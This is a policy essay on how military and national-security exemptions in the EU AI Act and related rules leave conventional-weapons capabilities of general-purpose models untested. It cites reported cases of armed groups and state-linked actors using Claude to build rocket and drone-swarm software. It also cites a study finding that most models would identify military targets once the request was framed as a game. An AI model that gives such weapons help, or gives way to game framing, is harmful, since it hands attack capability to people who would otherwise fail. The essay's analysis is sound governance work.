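# Military and national-security exemptions in AI law, and what they leave out of AI risk assessment

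## Why do military exemptions matter for general-purpose AI models?

A military exemption in AI law excludes AI made or used for defence from the rules that bind civilian AI. The usual reasoning is that armed forces have their own law and oversight, and that they need secrecy. This works reasonably well for a product with one job, such as the guidance software of a particular missile, but less well for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. A schoolteacher and an army may be using the same model. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the US Department of Defense had added Grok and ChatGPT to the AI portal it runs for its staff.

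Rules for civilian AI may exclude military use, and weapons rules may not cover general-purpose models such as chatbots. If both are true, nobody has a duty to find out what such a model could contribute to a conventional war, one fought without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### Models, systems and weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, describes how developers make a general-purpose model. They feed it enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and training adjusts the strength of the connections inside it until its outputs improve. These connection strengths are called model weights. Developers then refine the model on narrower material, a step called fine-tuning. The report gives radiological images as an example; a defence ministry could supply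 reconnaissance images in the same way.

An AI system is a model combined with an interface or other components so that people can use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The added components often include the filters that block dangerous requests. EU law treats models and systems separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them, so an inspector who looks at one application will not see the model's full range of capabilities.

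Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it. A company that keeps the weights private and sells access to the model can refuse requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. It loses most of that control if it publishes the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall released weights and that users can remove safeguards more easily.

### What a capability assessment does

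A capability assessment tests what a model can do, or help a person do, whatever its developer intends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one such assessment for *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Researchers showed models 6,000 photographs from a photo-sharing site, without location data or search tools, and asked where each was taken. Nobody had built these models to locate people. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had a median error of 385 km. The closest human comparison was 151 km, from elite players of a geography game, but it is a loose one because they used street-level views that they could move around in.

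Such a test measures ability, and a model may be able to do a task that it refuses. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that when the testing company Vals AI tried commercial models, about half identified military targets as soon as a user asked, and almost all did so once the user described the task as a game.

No developer can test for everything, so each one picks risk domains, the categories of harm it will examine. Staff then write tests for each chosen domain, decide what level of performance would cause alarm, and build safeguards to match. The developer has no results for the domains it didn't pick, and readers of its published safety report can easily mistake that absence for evidence that the risk is low.

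Assessments of how general-purpose AI could be misused usually centre on CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues give malicious use four chapters, on criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, with no separate chapter on conventional weapons. A reasonable argument for this focus is that a pandemic could kill far more people than any drone, and expert testing is expensive. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, counters that AI assistance is more likely to lead to better conventional attacks, because terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives.

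In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that attention to hypothetical CBRN weapons had crowded out surveillance and targeting, for which armies were already using AI. Their evidence on general-purpose models was thin. They acknowledged that the Israeli targeting systems they discussed were not general-purpose models, and much of their other evidence consisted of proposals and contractors' marketing. More evidence has since emerged. Anthropic added filters against weapons development after it caught users doing such work with Claude, which suggests that misuse in this domain began before the safeguard was in place.

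### What counts as a military-relevant capability

A military-relevant capability is an ability that is useful in conventional warfare. Examples, in general terms:

- finding vehicles or equipment in aerial and satellite imagery;
- working out who or where a person is from photographs and posts;
- ranking targets and drafting a plan to strike them;
- writing software that steers a drone or coordinates a group of them.

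Most of these military abilities also have civilian uses. A system that can find tanks can also find stranded lorries after a flood, and a farmer's survey drones need coordinating just as military drones do. This makes the abilities hard to ban outright, but evaluators can still measure them. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) suggest testing systems on existing collections of overhead images or in detailed simulators. The tests could score how many real targets a system finds and how many of its detections are correct as the sensor gets worse, or whether a group of machines completes its task after losing some members. They also warn against testing knowledge alone, since a model may answer questions about a weapon correctly and still be unable to help build one.

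Gupta and Reddie's larger objection is that the military AI that matters most is small and specialised, so general-purpose models may not deserve this attention at all. Ukrainian forces run models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap hardware. If combat relies mainly on models like these, a law about general-purpose models covers the wrong systems.

General-purpose models can be used to build a drone's software, although the objection is right that the drones themselves run small, specialised models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations that the company shut down, describes a Russia-based team that used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones, including a small onboard model to control their behaviour. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Testing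 the general-purpose model would therefore have been informative, even though it was never going to run on the drones. OpenAI likewise describes the boundary between specialised and general military AI as blurring.

### Uplift to an army and uplift to an armed group

Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. It depends heavily on who the user is.

A state's armed forces already have analysts, engineers, weapons and a budget, so a model mostly saves them time, letting the same staff search more images and draft more plans. An armed group may have nobody who can write guidance software, in which case the model supplies the missing skill. According to the article in Breaking Defense, technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks. The article also cites a study that found Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, was using AI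 to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons.

Anthropic's cases include both kinds of user. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket. The cell test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, developed 12 versions of a software suite for suppressing air defences and switched its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic judged the Russian drone team to be freelancers, though they claimed state funding. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) describes an actor with links to Iran who used Claude to try to target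 American naval forces.

Testers should measure different things for armed groups and armies. For an armed group, the useful experiment is whether a model lets untrained people complete a task they would otherwise fail. For an army, it is how much faster or at how much larger a scale a competent team can work with the model. A model could add little in one of these experiments and a great deal in the other. Anthropic's evaluations measured neither effect directly, because the models worked alone, in simulations or on prepared data. The company also expects shortages of materials and manufacturing equipment to keep limiting many users.

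Governments also judge uplift, the gain in capability a model gives its user, differently depending on who gets it. A defence ministry buys a model for that gain, but when an armed group gets it, it is a harm that safety testing is supposed to anticipate.

### Governing a use and assessing a capability

Road law offers a comparison. In many countries an ambulance may break the speed limit only on an emergency call, so the exemption depends on the purpose of the journey. Suppose the law also requires a brake inspection for every vehicle above a certain weight. That duty applies regardless of the driver or destination, because a heavy vehicle with bad brakes is dangerous whoever drives it. Weight is only a rough measure of the damage a vehicle could do, but an inspector can check it easily.

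The ambulance's freedom from the speed limit is a purpose-based exemption, which removes something from a law because of what people use it for. The brake inspection is a capability-based obligation, which depends on what the thing can do, or on a proxy for that. In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model.

A law can exempt military uses of AI and still require developers to test the underlying model. Whether the exemption removes that duty depends on the law's wording. Even where the duty remains, testing reveals only the risks it covers. A developer that tests only for biological and cyber risks will learn little about the risks of using the model in drones.

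Schwab and colleagues sort AI prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome. A ban on a capability implies that someone evaluates the system beforehand, because there is no other way to know whether it complies. A ban on a use implies policing people's conduct, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability after the harm. Across the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, which did not include the United States or China, bans on uses were nearly four times as common as bans on capabilities. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

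These findings cover only civilian law. Schwab and colleagues deliberately excluded defence instruments because governments often do not publish them, so failing to find one does not show that none exists. Their clearest example of a military exemption is the EU's, which Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* describes as sweeping. Whether purpose or capability is the better basis for such rules is a separate dispute.

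### An example model in three forms

A single hypothetical case makes it easier to compare laws. The example model is a general-purpose model that can find vehicles in imagery, propose a strike plan and write code to coordinate drones. Its developer set out to build none of these abilities. They follow from general skill with pictures, planning and programming. The model exists in three forms:

- **(a) A public service.** Anyone can open an account. The developer keeps the weights, filters requests and can ban users.
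- **(b) A version made only for a defence ministry.** The developer has fine-tuned it for military work and supplies it to no one else. There are real counterparts: Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, covers the Pentagon's early deployments of military-tuned commercial models.
- **(c) Downloadable weights**, which a foreign force or an armed group runs on its own computers. The developer cannot see what they do with it. The Chinese air-defence researcher in Anthropic's account had a model of this sort, self-hosted on an internal network, working alongside Claude.

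The three forms have a common origin and much the same abilities, but they differ in who uses them, what they are used for, and who could still intervene. A purpose-based rule depends on those facts.

Does any set of rules require someone to test whether the example model can find the vehicles, plan the strike and coordinate the drones? Those that might apply are the EU AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for defence; the California and New York laws on large AI developers, each of which defines catastrophic risk; the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons; states' legal reviews of new weapons; the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons; defence departments' own testing and purchasing rules; states' political declarations on military AI; and export controls.

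## How far does the EU AI Act's military exclusion reach?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and works largely like product-safety law, requiring suppliers to make sure a system meets the rules before they sell it. The Act bans a few practices, including some scoring of citizens on their social behaviour, and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess who might commit a crime. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security purposes from these rules.

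The reach of the military exclusion depends on a few phrases in Article 2(3). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reprints the provision beside the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. The 2024 wording is still current. The EU amended other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, but did not change this one.

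### Article 2(3), phrase by phrase

The provision first excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law". This limit would exist anyway, because the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties. The same sentence protects the member states' "competences", or legal powers, over national security. That protection applies whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the task, so it still holds when a government hands intelligence work to a contractor.

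The next sentence, which matters most to companies, takes AI systems out of the Act "where and in so far" as anyone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these terms. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free, including by download or online access. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, which includes an organisation's first use of a system it built for itself. "Use" covers everything afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

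TheSAME system can be under the Act for one purpose and outside it for another, because the exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as its conditions are met. "Exclusively" is better read as describing a particular sale or use. If it meant that a product must never have a civilian use, an army that planned an operation with an ordinary office chatbot would have to follow the Act, contrary to Recital 24. A sale to a defence ministry alone is exclusively military, but offering the same software to a ministry and a police force is not.

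A European Commission question-and-answer page for the public describes the exclusion more loosely than the Act does, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2(3) doesn't mention design. Under a design test, an arms maker's image software would stay exempt after a police force bought it, and a civilian chatbot would stay under the Act while soldiers used it for targeting. Under the Act's actual wording, the police software is covered and the soldiers' use of the chatbot is exempt.

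The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". It therefore covers a private arms company's military work, but a defence ministry does not qualify just because of what it is.

The last sentence of Article 2(3) deals with systems abroad. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if its system's output is used in the EU, because firms could otherwise escape the rules by running their software elsewhere. An American system that analysed satellite images in Virginia and sent the results to an army headquarters in Poland could fall under this rule. Article 2(3) excludes the system if it has not been placed on the EU market or put into service there, and its output is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion for systems abroad lacks the words "where and in so far", so sharing the same results with the border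 police might bring the whole system under the Act.

The military exclusions mention only AI systems, while the research exclusions a few lines later also mention models. Model developers' duties therefore need to be considered separately.

### The reasons in Recital 24

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence purposes, the second reason is that defence policy is subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The recital also bases the national security exclusion on operational needs and national rules.

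This reasoning also fits weapons better than general-purpose systems that an army uses to summarise reports or search photographs, but the exclusion covers both. Whether international law requires anyone to examine such a general-purpose system depends on the rules for weapons reviews, the legal checks that states make before using a new weapon.

### How the wording changed

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), compares this with the next version, in which Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU, added "or national security". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position in 2022 that excluded national security, defence and military purposes, according to eucrim's *Council's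 Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The campaign group The Good Lobby says France was largely responsible for the member states' changes to the final text.

The final text also dropped the word "developed". Under the 2021 wording, a supplier could have argued that a system developed for an army stayed exempt however it was later sold or used. The adopted wording rules out that argument by applying the test to each sale and use.

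Civil society groups objected mainly to the exclusion's vagueness and to the addition of national security. In a paper endorsed by EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, ECNL pointed out that the EU treaties mention military operations, assets and capabilities but never define "military purposes". This leaves it unclear whether a peacekeeping force's use of face recognition that also infers emotions would count as a military purpose. The final Act doesn't define the term either.

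The groups argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will be used only for national security. Their example was Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that police forces had allegedly also used and abused. They also feared that governments would revive banned practices under the national security label. ECNL proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and keeping national security exemptions subject to EU law, but the legislators adopted neither proposal.

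### Where national security ends

The Act does not define national security, so the Commission's guidelines borrow a definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 Court of Justice judgment. National security is the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. In other cases, the Court has held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside national security.

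*La Quadrature du Net* and its companion case, *Privacy International*, also show that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by declaring that a measure protects national security. Both concerned national laws that made telecoms companies retain customers' traffic and location data, or pass it to the authorities. EU law forbids such blanket requirements even when their purpose is national security, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), although a state that faces a serious threat has more latitude.

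Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court, took a similar view in March 2026. Her opinion, reported in Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures*, concerns an Estonian law that lets the authorities keep high-risk suppliers' equipment out of 5G networks. She accepted that the law rested on national security but concluded that it must still pass a strict proportionality review, which tests whether a measure goes further than its aim requires. The opinion does not bind the Court.

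Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law. The Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity and applied EU law where a state imposed duties on private companies, but Article 2(3) exempts private companies too. The argument is open to question because governments in the telecoms cases were trying to escape EU rules that already applied, whereas the EU's own legislators set the limits of the AI Act. The judgments don't obviously oblige them to regulate further. Even if Article 2(3) stands, a security agency that runs AI on personal data from an internet provider, for example, must still respect EU data protection law, as Vogiatzoglou also points out.

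A more practical difficulty is separating national security from public security. The Act's definition of law enforcement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, includes preventing threats to public security. The Act therefore covers systems that police use for public security but not systems used for national security. But EU legislation describes public security in nearly the same terms as national security, as a matter of serious threats to institutions, essential services, the survival of the population and military interests.

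According to the Court, a threat to national security is graver and more specific than the general, permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects that a developer cannot apply this test before a sale, because it depends on circumstances that have not yet arisen. National security and law enforcement also overlap in the case of terrorism. The Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security, and preventing a terrorist attack is one of the law enforcement purposes for which the Act permits real-time face recognition in public.

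CDT Europe's *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) urged the Commission to prevent anyone from exploiting this overlap at the expense of fundamental rights. So far the concern is mostly about what governments could do. Hungary used facial recognition against protesters after making it a crime to take part in Pride events, but Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* noted that Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption. Member states can add their own safeguards, as the group Danes je nov dan recommended for Slovenia in EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025).

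How narrowly a court reads "national security" matters little for strike planning, because an army that plans an air strike has a military purpose regardless. The uncertainty affects the same software when an interior ministry, a border force or an intelligence service uses it.

### Similar exclusions elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention with comparable gaps in 2024. *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes* (Jurić, 2024) finds that both the convention and the AI Act make broad national security exceptions that cover private as well as public bodies. The convention excludes national defence altogether. States also need not apply it to national security, though it restates their existing duties to protect human rights and democracy. Verfassungsblog's article calls the national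 security exception particularly hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The Korean government therefore defines what is exempt, whereas in the EU suppliers and users first judge their own purposes.

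### Four cases

In the purely military case, a company supplies form (b) of the example model, the version made for a defence ministry, only to that ministry. Neither the sale nor the ministry's use falls under the Act's rules for AI systems. The company does not have to carry out a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale, and even the Act's bans do not apply. If the ministry wants to know how well the system finds vehicles or plans strikes, it has to test this itself or require the company to do so.

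The company now offers the same product to the ministry and to a police force, which makes it dual-purpose. Under Recital 24, the Act covers the product and the company must make it comply, although the ministry can still use it for military purposes. Vogiatzoglou expects such suppliers to need two versions, one compliant and one not, but doubts that a separate security version would be profitable. A single compliant version could serve both customers.

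Compliance would not mean testing the product's military abilities, however, because the high-risk category depends on intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Form (a), the public service, could qualify in this way. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and border control, not warfare. The service might be high-risk because an employer could use it to rank applicants, and the provider would then assess it for that use. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. One could argue that this includes an armed group planning an attack, but nothing on the list would prompt a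 provider to consider it.

**Military turned civilian.** The ministry lends form (b) to a rescue service, which uses it to search flood images for stranded lorries. Even temporary humanitarian use brings the system under the Act. As the user, the rescue service must ensure that the system complies, and the Commission's guidelines require it to check this beforehand. Searching for lorries might involve few obligations, but a police force that used the system to identify people would face many more. Most of those obligations are not yet in effect, because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025.

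Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Tech Policy Press that a check at this stage comes too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected the data, how they trained the model or what assumptions they built in. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is already governed, since defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that these standards were enough for systems that keep changing.

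Gambula is right that such standards exist, but they serve the army's needs. A system can pass an acceptance test by reliably finding trucks in a war zone, without anyone checking whether its training data were lawful or representative of civilians. The 2026 amendments help a little by requiring the original supplier to provide documentation, known failure modes and access for testing when someone turns its system into a high-risk one. But a supplier avoids this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A defence contractor could do that, or argue that the Act never covered its military sale. The police force would still have to show that the system complied, but without the records it needed to do so, which supports Ajanovic's objection.

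There are many opportunities for military AI systems to move into civilian use. The Spanish company Indra leads a €13.5 million EU-funded project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks, and it also markets an AI product for both defence and civil infrastructure. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to systems from the European Defence Fund after their projects end. The EU would have no central record if a military system had moved into civilian use without checks, though this evidence does not show that one has.

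**Civilian turned military.** If an army starts using form (a) to find vehicles in drone footage, Recital 24 puts that use outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the system. The supplier keeps its duties for the civilian service, but the Act doesn't require anyone to re-examine the system when the army starts using it, although it does require a check when a system moves from an army to the police. General-purpose models often move from civilian to military use, as the commercial chatbots on the Pentagon's portal did.

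The Act has even less reach over form (c), the downloadable weights. A foreign army that runs a system on them in its own country is normally outside the Act, and systems under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules. An armed group inside the EU probably could not claim the military exclusion, because Recital 24 bases that exclusion on states' defence policies. The group could not rely on the separate exemption for personal use either, which in the Commission's view does not cover crime. But a group planning an attack will not check whether it complies with the Act, so any useful assessment has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

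## Must providers test military capabilities under the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require some developers, whom the Act calls providers, to assess dangerous capabilities before release. The assessment may have to cover military capabilities, depending on whether the defence exclusion applies to models as well as systems and whether the risks that providers must assess include help with conventional weapons.

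### Does the military exclusion cover models?

Article 2(3) excludes military "AI systems" but does not mention models. The omission seems deliberate, because the Act's research exclusions name both. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Article 2(6), which exempts "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of systems or models before release.

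A model provider's duties also begin when it places the model on the EU market, and a customer's later use does not end them. If an army adopts a public model, the army's use of the resulting system is exempt, but the provider keeps every duty it already had for the model.

The argument is weaker for a model that a company supplies only to a defence ministry. The company could cite the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security from the whole Act, including its rules on models. An EU order to hand over a ministry's private model for inspection would plausibly interfere with those powers. The company could also argue that ministries usually buy a working system with a model inside it. The exclusion covers that system, so it would be odd if the Act still regulated its main component. Some military models never reach the EU market, because a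 ministry trained the model itself or because the only buyer is a government outside the EU.

On the Act's wording alone, a provider's duties probably survive a sale to a ministry inside the EU. A sale to one customer is still a supply in the course of business, which is the Act's test for placing something on the market. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and sells the system, and the duties for models then apply alongside those for systems. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, seems very unlikely to choose a classified model with no public version to establish this.

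### From systemic risk to a duty to test

Only providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have to assess dangerous capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

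Under Article 51, a model enters this class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission may consider its size, training data, types of input and output, test results and reach in the EU market. The obligation is capability-based because none of these criteria depends on whether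 the customers are civilians or soldiers.

Article 55 then imposes the duties, which MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* summarises. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The testing is meant to find systemic risks, so a provider doesn't have to test an ability merely because it could be dangerous.

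Recital 110 contains the Act's most direct reference to weapons in this context. As Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, it mentions lower barriers to entry, "including for weapons development". The phrase illustrates CBRN risks, so anyone extending it to rockets and drones would have to argue that the recital's examples are not exhaustive and that conventional weapons meet the definition in Article 3(65).

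That argument can be made, though parts of it are shaky. The gap between models in Anthropic's photograph test suggests that some military-relevant abilities are specific to the most advanced models. An attack on a European airport would clearly harm public security. One group's rocket is not a risk "at scale", but a public service or downloadable weights that could help any group build one might be.

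The Act's geographic scope is the bigger obstacle. Article 3(65) requires an impact on the EU market, and Article 55 concerns risks at EU level. The Yemeni rocket cell and the Chinese air-defence researcher in Anthropic's account were preparing for wars elsewhere. A provider could accept that its model would make such a war deadlier and still conclude that the risk was not systemic under the Act. But the same model might also help someone attack a European city, and assessing that risk would produce evidence relevant to wars elsewhere too.

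### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act leaves the choice of tests open, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. Even for signatories, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a provider could in principle follow the whole Code and still miss something the Act requires.

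Signatories must treat four risks as systemic in every case:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making CBRN weapons easier for malicious people to design or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
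- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The mandatory list omits conventional weapons, although its four risks overlap with military work. Testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws is as relevant to its use by an army's cyber unit as to its use by a criminal gang. But the list includes no comparable test of whether the model could plan an air strike.

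The Code also has a process for identifying other risks. A signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the four specified risks as a minimum and says providers are expected to look for others. The Code's examples of other risks include major accidents, threats to privacy, concentration of power and non-human welfare. Terrorism and armed attack are not among them, but the provider must consider risks to public security when compiling its list.

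When compiling this list, a signatory must take into account relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. A competitor whose model writes code as well as Claude would have difficulty explaining why Anthropic's rocket and drone cases were irrelevant to its own list. Signatories must also consider information that the AI Office or its scientific panel gives them. The AI Office could therefore require every signatory to consider conventional weapons by sending a letter or publishing a notice, without amending the Act or the Code, although each signatory would still decide whether the risk was systemic.

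### Weapons beyond CBRN

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints in full an appendix listing capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. One item extends beyond CBRN to "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities".

The word "such" may limit the phrase to weapons comparable to CBRN weapons in their capacity for mass harm, which would leave out a small guided rocket. But CBRN already covers the usual categories of weapons of mass destruction, so on a very narrow reading the extra words would add almost nothing. They could plausibly cover missiles and large explosive devices. Under the Code, readers should resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is, and favour interpretations that serve the Code's purpose of assessing systemic risk. Those instructions favour including at least the more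 destructive conventional weapons.

Other items on the list describe the example model rather well, including long-horizon planning, processing several kinds of data (such as text and images), using tools and controlling physical systems.

However, signatories use the list of risk sources to analyse risks they have already identified, so listing a capability there does not oblige them to test it. A provider could note that its model plans well, consider how this affects the risk of cyberattacks, and never examine military planning.

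The Code therefore permits signatories to treat conventional military capability as a risk domain. They must consider it when the evidence suggests they should, but they need not test for it unless they conclude that the risk is systemic. The Code does not ban wider testing, since it calls on providers to look beyond the four specified risks and invokes the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

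The Code, however, gives signatories an incentive not to identify conventional attack as a systemic risk. A signatory that does so must run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must hold back the model or add safeguards. Its testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, which may mean fine-tuning it as an armed group would. A signatory that judges the risk not to be systemic avoids all of this work. It still has to report its risk assessment to the AI Office, which can challenge the omission, but only if its staff know enough about weapons to notice it.

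Providers may reasonably object that they lack military expertise and cannot see the classified information that would make a test realistic. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include proxy evaluations for classified material, which address part of this problem. For example, a provider could test how well a model identifies vehicles in published images instead of secret ones. It could also run an uplift study, which the Code also lists, using a harmless version of a task.

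### When the definitions leave out a dangerous model

The Code's list is useful only for models that fall within the Act's definitions. Qureshi and colleagues use ESM3, a model that designs proteins, to show how much can depend on whether a model meets those definitions. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

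The researchers compared ESM3's abilities with seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack, and judged that the model could make four of them easier. They based this on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They also cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological design tools add much to the real-world danger. Even so, the possible harm belongs to the first category on the Code's mandatory list, but a provider following the Commission's guidelines would probably conclude that it did not have to do an assessment.

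Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act leaves open whether many tasks within biology are enough. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models use two indicators: training compute above 10²³ operations, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The smallest version of ESM3 was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, so it meets the compute indicator, but it works with proteins rather than human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

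The 10²⁵ presumption does not apply, because this version falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate models below it, and its criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But it can designate only general-purpose models, so this version would still have to meet that definition. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and revise its guidelines, which it could do without new legislation. A more durable solution would be to amend Article 51 so that a model could qualify as a systemic risk without being general-purpose.

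Small military models fall outside the definition for much the same reason. A vision model that only recognises vehicles from a drone generates no language and uses little training compute. If a company sells it only to an army, the military exclusion also takes the system out of the Act's scope. Gupta and Reddie object that the most important military AI is small and specialised. Article 55 could not cover such models, however broadly anyone read the Code's list of risks. A large model that helped someone build the drone's software could still meet the definition.

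Providers may also leave the class as more capable models appear. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider raising it or using other criteria. This would exempt companies with unremarkable models, which makes sense for risks that only the newest models create but less sense for conventional weapons, because a model that can help an untrained group guide a rocket this year will still be able to do so when a dozen better models exist.

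### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months, or indefinitely, without selling it. Pistillo calls this internal deployment and gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used for six months before releasing it publicly. He considers it an open question whether the Act applies to such models. Some of its scope provisions could cover them, but its exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release could exclude them.

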